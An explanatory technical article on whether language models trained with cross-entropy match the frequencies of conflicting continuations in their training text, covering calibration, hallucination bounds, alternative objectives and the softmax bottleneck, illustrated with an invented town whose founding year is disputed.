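# Cross-entropy and conflicting continuations: do language models reproduce the frequencies in their training data?

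## What conflicting continuations are, and how a match is measured

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the words before it. Developers train it on a very large body of text, called a corpus, using an algorithm that adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Any corpus that large contains conflicts. Two articles give different dates for the same event, or the same phrase ends differently in different places. In theory, training should lead the model to give each ending a probability equal to its share in the corpus. Real models and their training are finite, though, so researchers have to check whether this happens.

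### A town with two founding years

Suppose a corpus gives two founding dates for Ostley, an invented town. It contains "Settlers founded Ostley in 1847" seven times and "Settlers founded Ostley in 1852" three times. The true year is 1852, the seven wrong copies all come from one guidebook, and nothing in the ten sentences shows which year is right. After training, we give the model the words "Settlers founded Ostley in" and read its probabilities for the two years. It might give 1847 70% and 1852 30%, matching the data. It might put nearly all the probability on 1847. Or it might give 1852 the higher probability, if other text in the corpus, such as an account of when the railway reached the region, is evidence against the earlier date.

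A model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Settlers" is probably one token, while an unfamiliar name like Ostley probably splits into two, perhaps "Ost" and "ley". The context is the sequence of tokens before the one the model is predicting, here everything up to "in", and the continuation is what follows, here the year. Two continuations conflict when they cannot both be right, or when the context does not decide between them. If the year is itself two tokens, "18" and then "47" or "52", its probability is the product of the two token probabilities. The two years differ only in the second token, so their probabilities are 1 × 0.7 for 1847 and 1 × 0.3 for 1852.

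To predict the next token, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If all other tokens have very low scores, the model gives 70/30 when the score of 1847 is 0.85 above that of 1852, and 90/10 when the gap is 2.20. No finite gap gives exactly 100/0, but a large one comes very close. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, treat next-token prediction as a classification problem. Most of the network turns the context into a list of numbers, and the last layer classifies that list by which token comes next.

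For any fixed setting of the network, the same context produces the same probabilities. The model has no way of predicting 1847 on the seven occasions and 1852 on the other three, because its input is identical on all ten. Nor does "70/30" ever appear as a target. As Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, explain, ordinary training treats the token that actually came next as if it had probability 1. The loss on that occasion is −ln *q*, where *q* is the model's probability for that token. So seven occasions push 1847 up and three push 1852 up, and the average loss over the ten is

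−0.7 ln *q*(1847) − 0.3 ln *q*(1852).

This average is the cross-entropy. Groot and colleagues use the same formula when they train a model on many people's answers to one context at once, so a single 70/30 target gives the same average loss as ten separate targets, seven with one answer and three with the other. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (Sathe and Sarawagi, 2024) states that the model's probabilities should equal the fractions in the corpus at the end of training. Its example is the context "The United", which is followed by different tokens at different places in the corpus.

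Those fractions are conditional frequencies. Each is the number of times the context occurs with a given continuation, divided by the total number of times the context occurs, which gives 7/10 for 1847 and 3/10 for 1852. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) calls the full set of these fractions after one context an empirical next-token distribution. Frequency matching means that the model's probabilities equal these fractions in each context. This is stricter than calibration, which only requires the probabilities to be right on average over many cases.

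The Ostley corpus is unrealistic because all ten copies have exactly the same context, as if each sentence were its own document. In real text, the ten sentences would follow ten different paragraphs, and the context includes all the preceding text that fits in the model's window. If only identical contexts are grouped together, there are ten contexts with one continuation each, so every conditional frequency is 100% and the counts show no conflict. Izzo estimates how often this happens for Pythia, a family of openly available models with a window of 2,048 tokens. Strings of 20 or more tokens rarely recur in the training text, so at most about 1% of randomly drawn contexts would be short enough to avoid this problem. *Speech and Language Processing*, the textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), similarly notes that even the entire web is too small to count whole sentences reliably, because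 people keep writing new ones.

Researchers comparing a model's probabilities with counts therefore pick short or much-repeated strings, or cut the context down to its last few tokens. For other contexts, the model's probabilities depend on how it generalises from similar ones, and the exact counts are not a useful target.

### Where the conflicts come from

A 70/30 split can have quite different origins, and the counts look the same in each case.

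A text can often continue in more than one good way. Zucchet and colleagues suggest "mat", "floor" and "couch" after "the cat sat on the", and all three are acceptable. Ilia and Aziz (2024) studied this variety in *Predict the Next Word*, using the Provo Corpus, a set of 55 English passages. For each of 2,687 opening stretches of these passages, about 40 people had each supplied the word they thought came next. When answers spread over many words, the spread reflects how people use the language, and a model that put all its probability on the most popular word would misrepresent it.

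Ostley, as described so far, is a case of disagreement or error, in which one event has two dates and at most one of them is right. Such cases are fairly common even in text that people regard as reliable. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 short factual statements at random from English Wikipedia and searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. Their software flagged 44 statements, and people confirmed 23 of them. The rate is therefore about 3.3%, with a 99% interval from 1.6% to 5.0%, and the true rate is probably higher because the software can miss contradictions. In a larger set of inconsistencies they collected, 54.7% were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in dates or years. In one case much like Ostley, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received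 the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article put the creation of the title 23 years earlier.

Contradictions like these rarely follow exactly the same context. One date appears in a biography and the other in a table, with different words before each, so counting exact strings would not reveal the conflict. The 3.3% figure shows that training text contains a fair amount of conflicting information, but it is very weak evidence of how often the same context has conflicting continuations.

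The remaining possibility is that the context lacks information. Suppose there are two towns called Ostley, in different counties, and settlers founded one in 1847 and the other in 1852. Then all ten sentences are true, but the context "Settlers founded Ostley in" doesn't determine the year because it omits the county. If the model's context included a preceding sentence that named the county, the 70/30 split would separate into two contexts with one answer each. Semnani and colleagues encountered this problem often enough to add a step to their software that distinguishes between people or things with similar names. The inconsistencies they catalogue include confusions of this kind and conflicts between statements about different times.

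A reader would want a different response in each case: varied answers where several are valid, the correct year where one source is wrong, and perhaps a question about the county where the name is ambiguous. Cross-entropy does not distinguish these cases, because it depends only on which tokens followed the context and how often. A corpus with one misdated town and a corpus with two correctly dated towns therefore produce the same loss for the same probabilities, as long as the context omits the cue that would determine the year.

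### How far 90/10 is from 70/30

Say the trained model gives 90% to 1847 and 10% to 1852. We can measure how this differs from the data in several ways, and a difference that is large by one measure may be small by another. All the measures below use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities *p* it is −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over all continuations. For the data this gives 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats, and for the model 0.325. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive number, the effective support size, which is roughly the number of continuations that compete. It is 1.84 for the data and 1.38 for the model. Zucchet and colleagues measure ambiguity this way because the number equals *k* when *k* tokens are equally likely, and because tokens with almost no probability hardly affect it. But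 it describes only one distribution at a time, so a model that gave 10% to 1847 and 90% to 1852 would also have an effective support size of 1.38.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities *q* in place of the true ones *p*, and equals Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*). Here that is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154 nats. Cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence, 0.611 + 0.154 = 0.765 nats. Entropy depends only on the data, so training can reduce only the KL divergence. Swapping *p* and *q* gives a different KL divergence, 0.116 nats.

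Total variation distance is simpler. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which here is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A value of 0.2 means that one fifth of the total probability would have to move from one continuation to the other for the distributions to match.

| Model's probabilities (1847/1852) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence from the data | Total variation distance | Effective support size |
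|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30, same as the data | 0.611 | 0 | 0 | 1.84 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 90/10 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.20 | 1.38 |
| 99/1, nearly settled on the majority | 1.389 | 0.778 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| 10/90, favouring the true year | 1.643 | 1.033 | 0.60 | 1.38 |

The 50/50 and 90/10 models are equally far from the data in total variation, but the second has almost twice the KL divergence. KL divergence depends on ratios, and the 90/10 model gives the rarer year a third of the probability it should have. As that probability shrinks towards zero, KL divergence grows without limit, while total variation never exceeds 0.3. This difference between the measures affects how to read the evidence, because the training loss rises and falls with KL divergence, but Izzo, Ilia and Aziz, and Groot and colleagues report total variation. In the last row, the model that leans towards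 the truth has the highest loss of the five on this corpus.

With real data the distance also needs a baseline, because small samples differ by chance. Ilia and Aziz split the human answers for each context into two groups, and the average total variation distance between the groups was 0.42, although both came from the same pool of people. The distance between people and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was 0.64. The meaningful gap is therefore the difference between the two figures, about 0.2. To judge its size, Ilia and Aziz replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones, and had to replace about 60% of them before the distances looked like those between people. GPT-2 thus falls well short of matching human guesses, but it may still be closer to the frequencies in its own training text, which this experiment did not count.

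### Probabilities and the text a model writes

Users mostly see text, not probabilities. To write text, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the context and repeats. It can pick by sampling, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as generating a random number and choosing a word according to its probability. A model at 70/30 then writes 1847 about seven times in ten. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so models at 51/49, 70/30 and 99/1 all write 1847 every time. A hundred identical answers from greedy decoding are therefore not evidence that the model gives 1852 little or no probability.

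Estimating the probabilities from samples takes a lot of samples. In ten samples, a model at 70/30 has about a 15% chance of producing 1847 nine or ten times, and could then easily be mistaken for a model at 90/10. Ilia and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per context from GPT-2. With an open model, one can avoid the problem by reading the token probabilities directly. It also helps to study a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token in a large corpus, because the later stages that produce a chatbot use other data and partly other goals.

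Mathematical analysis can show which probabilities minimise the loss and which networks can represent them. In an artificial language, the experimenter chooses the true probabilities in advance, so a model's probabilities can be compared with them. In real training text, the model's probabilities can be compared with counts instead, but only where contexts recur. Experimenters can also train a model on texts that deliberately contradict each other, with or without cues to their source, to see which version the model ends up favouring.

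## What the minimum of cross-entropy requires

### Why the minimum lies at the conditional frequencies

Of all the probabilities a model could give after "Settlers founded Ostley in", 70/30 has the lowest cross-entropy on a corpus with seven copies of 1847 and three of 1852. The proof is short and works for any number of continuations. Let *p* be the conditional frequencies after one context and *q* the model's probabilities. Since cross-entropy is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), and the model can change only the second, we just need to show that the KL divergence is never negative. For any positive *x*, ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1. Putting *x* = *q*/*p* and summing over the continuations that occur in the data gives

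Σ *p* ln(*q*/*p*) ≤ Σ *p*(*q*/*p* − 1) = Σ *q* − Σ *p* ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the frequencies sum to 1 and the model's probabilities for those continuations sum to at most 1. The left side is the negative of the KL divergence, so the KL divergence is zero when *q* = *p* for every continuation and positive otherwise.

For Ostley, the loss can't go below the entropy, 0.611 nats. At 100/0 the loss is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to the year in three of the sentences. Near the minimum, though, the loss changes very little. At 75/25 it is only 0.006 nats above the minimum, so closing the remaining gap would barely reduce it.

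The training loss for a whole corpus is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each one occurs. If the model could set its probabilities for each context separately, it would minimize this average by minimizing the loss in each context, and it would match every conditional frequency in the corpus. Izzo states this result on the condition that the network can represent any function of its input.

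### The same result from the gradient

Training lowers the loss in small steps. After each batch of text, the algorithm computes how the loss would change with each parameter (the gradient) and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let *z* stand for the scores that softmax turns into the probabilities *q*. If token *k* came next, the loss is −ln *q*ₖ = −*z*ₖ + ln Σ exp(*z*ⱼ). Its derivative with respect to the score of token *i* is *q*ᵢ − 1 if *i* came next and *q*ᵢ if it did not, which is the predicted probability minus the observed outcome (1 or 0).

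Suppose the model gives 1847 a probability of 90%. On the seven occasions when 1847 comes next, the derivative for its score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the score rises slightly. On the other three, the derivative is 0.9, so the score falls by much more. The average derivative is (7 × −0.1 + 3 × 0.9)/10 = 0.2, so the score falls overall. At 70%, the rises and falls cancel, since 7 × −0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 0. In general, the average derivative for each continuation is *q* − *p*, which is zero for every continuation only when the model's probabilities equal the conditional frequencies. The loss is also convex in the scores, so it has no local minimum at any other probabilities.

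Even when the model's probabilities are at 70/30, each sentence moves the scores, so with a constant step size the probabilities keep fluctuating around the minimum. Sathe and Sarawagi reduced this noise by adding targets for short contexts that give the fraction of times each token came next in the corpus, instead of the single token that came next. These targets don't change the best probabilities for those contexts. Models trained with them reached the same loss on held-out text in nearly 50% fewer steps. We would expect such a speed-up if single tokens are noisy samples of the same target, although the added targets may also help in other ways, such as by making individual passages harder to memorise.

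### What the proof leaves open

Most long contexts occur only once in the training text, so their minimum loss is zero. Suppose again that the ten Ostley sentences follow ten different paragraphs. A model reaches the minimum loss on this corpus if it assigns 100% to 1847 after the seven paragraphs where that year follows, and 100% to 1852 after the other three. A model that assigns 70% to 1847 and 30% to 1852 after all ten has a loss of 0.611 on the year, compared with a minimum of zero.

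So for long contexts the theorem, taken literally, describes a model that has memorised which year followed which paragraph. The theorem doesn't specify the probabilities of what follows a paragraph that isn't in the corpus. If a real model gives 70/30 after each of these paragraphs, that is because it has treated them as alike.

Networks do treat contexts as alike, because they use the same parameters for all of them. In the extreme case, a network turns all ten contexts into the same list of numbers before its last layer, and must then give them all the same probabilities. The proof above then applies to the ten contexts as a group, and the best the network can do is 70/30. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and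 was completely out of" the right ending is "her mind", and after "He lost it and was completely out of" it is "his mind". The trigram model's input is "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, its best probabilities are 50/50, and half of its sampled endings are wrong. Each full context has only one right ending, so the conflict comes from the model's inability to tell the contexts apart.

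Modern networks fall between a lookup table and a trigram model. A change to one parameter that improves the prediction in one context usually alters the predictions in others. At a minimum over the parameters, the gaps *q* − *p* therefore only have to cancel out for each parameter, when weighted by how strongly it affects the scores in each context, so individual gaps can be nonzero. Limited capacity and imperfect optimisation add to the gaps, and developers stop training after a set number of steps whether or not the loss has reached a minimum.

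Developers cut the corpus into blocks, and the model predicts each token only from the earlier tokens in its block. Izzo points out that, strictly, the minimum therefore depends only on occurrences of a string at the start of a block. For the Pythia models, this is on average one occurrence in 2,049. The text at block starts is statistically no different from the rest, so the frequencies there differ from those in the whole corpus mainly by chance, but with so few occurrences the difference can be large.

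### Frequencies in the sample and in the process behind it

A corpus is a sample of what people write, so its frequencies differ by chance from those of the process that produced it. Suppose each person who writes about Ostley's founding has a 60% chance of dating it to 1847, independently of the others. Seven of ten sentences could easily give 1847, because the share in a sample of ten has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 sentences, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 points.

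Loss on the training corpus is lowest at 70/30, but expected loss on new text from the same writers is lowest at 60/40. On that new text, a model at 70/30 has an expected loss of 0.696 nats, compared with 0.673 for a model at 60/40. The difference is small here, but it can be enormous for a context that occurs only once in the corpus. A model that has memorised 1847 and assigns it a probability of 100% has infinite loss the first time a new document has 1852 after the same words.

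Training moves towards one or the other of the two sets of frequencies depending on how often the model sees the same text. If the model sees each document only once, it predicts the document before being adjusted to it, so on average the gradient is that of the loss on new text. With many passes over a small corpus, the model increasingly fits the sample. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) analyse the loss on the underlying process directly, partly because many large language models see their training text only once. They attribute the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers to developers training them to fit small datasets exactly.

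Real writers are not independent. If seven sentences are copied from one guidebook, only one person decided on the date, and the others copied it. The process that generates the text therefore has to include copying, and its frequencies describe what people publish, regardless of which year is correct.

### Calibration as a weaker guarantee

Since networks share parameters across contexts, we may have to settle for something weaker than frequency matching, such as calibration. Calibration requires, for example, that among all the cases to which a model gives a probability of 70%, 70% turn out as predicted. A calibrated model does not necessarily minimize the loss. Suppose two contexts are equally common, and a certain word follows the first 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time. A model that gives the word 70% after both is perfectly calibrated, though its probability is wrong by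 20 percentage points in each. Its average loss is 0.611 nats, compared with 0.509 for a model that matches both frequencies.

A low cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration, though people often assume it does. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that the true probabilities minimise its expected value, and the true probabilities are calibrated. But this guarantees calibration only at the minimum over all possible predictors. Błasiok and colleagues show that the best model in a restricted class can be badly calibrated. Their example uses logistic regression, which applies a fixed S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the inputs. There is one input, *x*. Half of the cases have label 0, with *x* spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1, with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the two ranges overlap, the true probability of label 1 is 50%. The curve with the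 lowest cross-entropy rises from about 19% to 81% across the overlap, because this shape fits the cases outside it better. When this model predicts 70%, the label is 1 only half the time.

Logistic regression lacks a way to correct its own output. If a model gives 90% to many answers, of which only 70% are right, replacing 90% with 70% in all those cases would cut the loss from 0.765 to 0.611. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment based only on its output, and not on the context, would lower its expected loss. A perfectly calibrated model can still be far from the true probabilities.

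A neural network cannot make arbitrarily abrupt adjustments, so they also prove a version for smooth ones. Let *g* be the most that a smooth adjustment to the score could reduce the cross-entropy. The adjustment may change the score by at most 4, and has a limit on how fast it can vary. Let *s* be the calibration error, measured as the largest average gap between outcomes and predictions under any smooth weighting between −1 and 1. Then

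2*s*² ≤ *g* ≤ 4*s*.

If no smooth adjustment could save more than 0.005 nats, for instance, the calibration error is at most 0.05.

It is less certain whether trained networks meet this condition. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a deep network can implement a smooth adjustment with a few extra layers, so if such an adjustment would greatly reduce the loss, either the training algorithm or the developers would probably have found it. They prove this for an idealised procedure that exactly minimises squared error plus a penalty on complexity, but for ordinary training the argument is heuristic. The theorem also covers only predictions with two outcomes, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to a whole vocabulary. I'd therefore treat it as a good explanation of why calibration is common in well-trained networks, but as much weaker evidence about any particular language model.

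A model can also be calibrated overall while making large errors that cancel between groups of cases. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within many overlapping groups at once. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of groups defined by ethnicity, race or income. For a language model, the groups could be sets of contexts, such as those from encyclopedias or those about railways. As the groups get smaller, multicalibration gets closer to frequency matching, and the two would be the same if every context were its own group.

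Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove that minimising squared error over all networks of a given size yields multicalibration, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. The proof starts from a lemma about correcting errors. Suppose a group makes up half of all cases and the model's probabilities for it are 0.2 too low on average. Averaged over all cases, this error is 0.1, and a simple correction for the group reduces the squared error by at least 0.1² = 0.01. A somewhat larger network can include the correction. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, gains of this size are possible at only a limited number of network sizes. At all other sizes, the best network has no large error in any of the groups. The result applies to groups that a small network can identify, and it requires training to get close to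 the lowest loss possible for the network's size, which nobody can verify for a large model.

### Why calibrated models state some falsehoods

A model could learn a falsehood from the guidebook error in the Ostley corpus. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that a calibrated model will produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Plausible falsehoods that a model generates are commonly called "hallucinations."

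Their proof assumes a simplified world in which documents are independent draws from one process, each document contains at most one factual statement, and the model writes without a prompt. The statements are arbitrary, such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day, and far more of them are false than true. The key assumption is that the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true.

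Suppose 20% of the facts in the training text appear there exactly once. By a classic statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, about 20% of the facts in new text from the same process will be ones that the training text does not contain. A calibrated model must then give unseen statements about 20% of its probability in total. But it can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

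hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. The factor of 300 means that false statements must outnumber true ones by a very wide margin. With 364 false statements for each true one, as for birthdays, that term alone would be 0.82 and the bound would be useless. For lunches the ratio is tiny. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound cannot be improved much in general.

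The bound gives different predictions for different kinds of facts. If half the statements about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model would be wrong about roughly half the lunches it describes. Titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them, and suspect that it does so because of limited capacity. The argument does not apply to arithmetic either, because a model can learn the rules.

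This result is consistent with the minimiser proof. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that exactly matched the frequencies in an error-free corpus would only repeat true sentences. It would give no probability to unseen facts, which make up 20% of new text, so its miscalibration relative to the process would be about 20% and the bound would fall to zero. Falsehoods arise when a model predicts text beyond its sample.

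Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models with prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They compare generating a statement with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. One can turn any language model into a classifier for this task by accepting the statements whose probability exceeds a threshold, set at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. In the version without prompts, they prove that

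error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ errors) − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of training text they make up. If the model gives them 80% and their true share is 70%, δ is 0.1. They show that δ equals the size of the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to scaling all those probabilities up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss. Training by cross-entropy should therefore make δ small in any network flexible enough to do the rescaling, by much the same reasoning as in the work on calibration.

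The extension also gives a bound for arbitrary facts that works for birthdays. If 20% of the *N* training examples concern people whose birthday appears only once, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ, again with a probability of at least 99%. With δ = 0, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The theorem therefore needs a lot of data to support the rule of thumb that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once.

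Kalai and colleagues accept that only calibrated models must hallucinate. They point out that a program could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know". They regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the cause of hallucination. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same assumptions about the world, a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration would then help only if the model also stopped producing new statements. Without an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the corpus grows, so it does not rule out that enough data would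 eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava remove this dependence on corpus size and conclude that more data alone will not eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

I think the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is a more serious limitation, and Das and Srivastava's result depends on it too. Much of what a language model has to predict is partly systematic. For example, an account of when the railway reached the region is evidence about Ostley's founding date, even if no sentence in the corpus gives the right year. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for such facts, and that documents containing many facts might reduce the minimum hallucination rate. Their measure of calibration is also hard to apply to a real model, because it concerns the meaning of statements, and one statement can be worded in a huge number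 of ways.

This framework also has an unusual definition of a fact, which is any statement that the process can produce. Das and Srivastava note that every statement in Wikipedia is therefore a fact for a model trained on Wikipedia. By this definition "Settlers founded Ostley in 1847" is a fact, and a model that repeats it 70% of the time is not hallucinating. The lower bounds therefore leave out errors that a model copies from its training text. Kalai and colleagues mention these errors as an additional source of error but do not analyse them formally.

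### Objectives with a different optimum

Whether a model matches frequencies depends on the loss. The table below shows five objectives applied to the Ostley corpus. The first two are losses, where lower is better, and the other three are scores, where higher is better.

| Objective | 50/50 | 70/30 | 90/10 | 100/0 | Best probabilities (1847/1852) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.765 | infinite | 70/30 |
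| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 70/30 |
| Accuracy of the most probable year | tie | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | any with 1847 above 50% |
| Chance that a sampled year matches the corpus | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 100/0 |
| Chance that a sampled year is the true one | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0/100 |

Squared error is also a proper loss and has the same optimum as cross-entropy. Accuracy depends only on which year the model ranks first, so a 51/49 split and a 99/1 split score the same. The last two rows are expected rewards, of the kind developers use in reinforcement learning. The expected reward is Σ *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*. This is linear in the probabilities, so the optimum puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, unless there is a tie.

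The gradient also shows the difference. The derivative of expected reward with respect to the score of answer *i* is *q*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*), where *R* is the current average reward. Any answer that does better than average keeps gaining probability until the best answer has all of it, and nothing in the formula holds an answer at 70%. If the reward depends on the true year, the frequencies in the corpus affect where training starts but not the optimum.

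Rewards also determine whether a model should say it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues show that if a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. If the model is 70% confident that the answer is 1847, guessing earns 0.7 points on average. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, guessing earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, so "I don't know" is better.

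Developers have tried other objectives for next-token training itself. Sathe and Sarawagi mention contrastive losses and unlikelihood training, which penalises unwanted tokens such as repetitions. They describe both as statistically inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data the model would not learn the true probabilities, and say that developers have not adopted them for large-scale pretraining. Cross-entropy remains the standard objective for base models, while later stages of training often use rewards. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, are consistent with this difference. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

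## Why finite networks miss ambiguous distributions

Real networks have limited capacity and training, so they can't match every conditional frequency. Zucchet and colleagues argue that, among contexts that occur equally often, these limits cause larger errors when more continuations compete. They call this the curse of ambiguity, trace it to four causes in a simplified network, and look for it in transformers, the type of network that nearly all large language models use.

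### A network reduced to its last layer

The last layer receives a list of *h* numbers called the embedding. For each of the *d* tokens in the vocabulary, it stores another list of *h* numbers, called a token vector, so it has *hd* parameters. It scores a token by multiplying the embedding and that token's vector entry by entry and adding up the results.

Zucchet and colleagues analyse this layer alone. For each context in their toy model, they choose *k* of the *d* tokens at random and give each a probability of 1/*k*. The embeddings are also random, except when they study what the best possible embeddings could achieve. Real distributions are rarely flat and real embeddings are far from random, but this setup lets them vary *k* while keeping everything else the same.

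### Ambiguous contexts take up more storage

One simple way to store a context in the last layer is to shift the vectors of its *k* tokens slightly towards its embedding. When the context comes up again, those tokens score higher than the rest, by 1 in suitable units. But the same token vectors also carry shifts for other contexts, whose embeddings overlap slightly with this one, and these add noise to the scores. If the layer stores *n* contexts, a given token is among the right ones for about *nk*/*d* of them. Each overlap has a variance of 1/*h*, so the noise has a variance of about *nk*/(*hd*). The layer can tell the right tokens from the others as long as the noise is small compared with 1, which limits the number of contexts to roughly

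*n* ∝ *hd*/*k*.

If *h* = 1,000 and *d* = 50,000, then *hd* is 50 million. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the layer can store 50 million contexts with one continuation each, 5 million with ten, or 500,000 with a hundred.

No other choice of weights can do much better, as Zucchet and colleagues prove by counting. With *hd* weights, the layer can produce only a limited number of different rankings of the tokens across all *n* contexts. The number of ways to assign *k* tokens to each context grows much faster with *n*. Once there are far more assignments than rankings, the layer almost certainly can't reproduce a random assignment.

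They also trained such a layer with *h* = *d* = 128 and *k* between 1 and 32. It stored 7 to 15 times as many contexts as the simple construction, and its capacity fell as *k* to the power −0.77, somewhat more slowly than 1/*k*. Between *k* = 4 and *k* = 16, capacity dropped from 1,028 contexts to 385, a factor of 2.7 rather than the 4 that 1/*k* would give. This is close to what we would expect from the amount of information stored per context, since specifying which 16 of 128 tokens are right takes about 2.8 times as many bits as specifying which 4 are.

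This experiment counted a context as stored if the *k* highest scores belonged to the right *k* tokens. This is much easier than matching frequencies, because a layer could pass while giving one token 60% and the others very little. A stricter definition requires the KL divergence in every context to stay below a threshold. Zucchet and colleagues prove that the simple construction still stores a number of contexts proportional to *hd*/*k* under this definition, with more logarithmic factors.

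### The softmax bottleneck

Even with very few contexts, the length of the embedding restricts which distributions the last layer can produce. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes this restriction using a table with a row for each context, a column for each token, and the logarithms of the true probabilities in its cells. The model's scores form a table of the same shape. Since every score combines *h* numbers from the context with *h* numbers from the token, the model's table has a rank of at most *h*, which means that all its rows can be built by scaling and adding the same *h* basic rows. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the probabilities, and it changes the rank by at most 1. So if the true table has a rank above *h* + 1, the model must be wrong in at least one context, however powerful the rest of the network is.

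Yang and colleagues could not prove that the true table has such a high rank for natural language, because nobody knows the true probabilities. They argued that it probably does, since next-word probabilities depend on context in too many subtle ways to be combinations of a few hundred basic patterns. Embeddings at the time had a few hundred entries, and vocabularies had up to about 100,000 words. To avoid the limit on rank, they computed several softmax distributions for each context and averaged the probabilities, since averaging the scores would leave the limit in place. On Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, this reduced the perplexity of a leading model from 57.3 to 54.4, with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is *e* raised to the cross-entropy, so cross-entropy fell by about 0.05 nats per word.

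The rank argument doesn't identify which words get the wrong probabilities. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) gives the example of a jester who can't decide whether to bow first to a king or to a woman. The sentence breaks off before the word for his choice. Ideally, a model would give "king" and "woman" 40% each. In the paper's example, GPT-2 gives "woman" 50%, "queen" 20% and "man" 10%, and "king" isn't among its top three.

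*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) illustrates the cause with a parallelogram. Similar words have similar token vectors, and the step from "man" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If the two steps were exactly equal, the scores of "king" and "woman" would add up to the same total as those of "queen" and "man" in every context. Softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities, so

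P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man).

If the probabilities of "king" and "woman" must have the same product as those of "queen" and "man", a model cannot give "king" and "woman" 40% each. Their product would be 0.16, while "queen" and "man" would share the remaining 20%, so their product could not exceed 0.01. If the true split were 50/50 between "king" and "woman", the lowest possible loss would come from giving all four words 25%, which puts half the probability on words that never follow.

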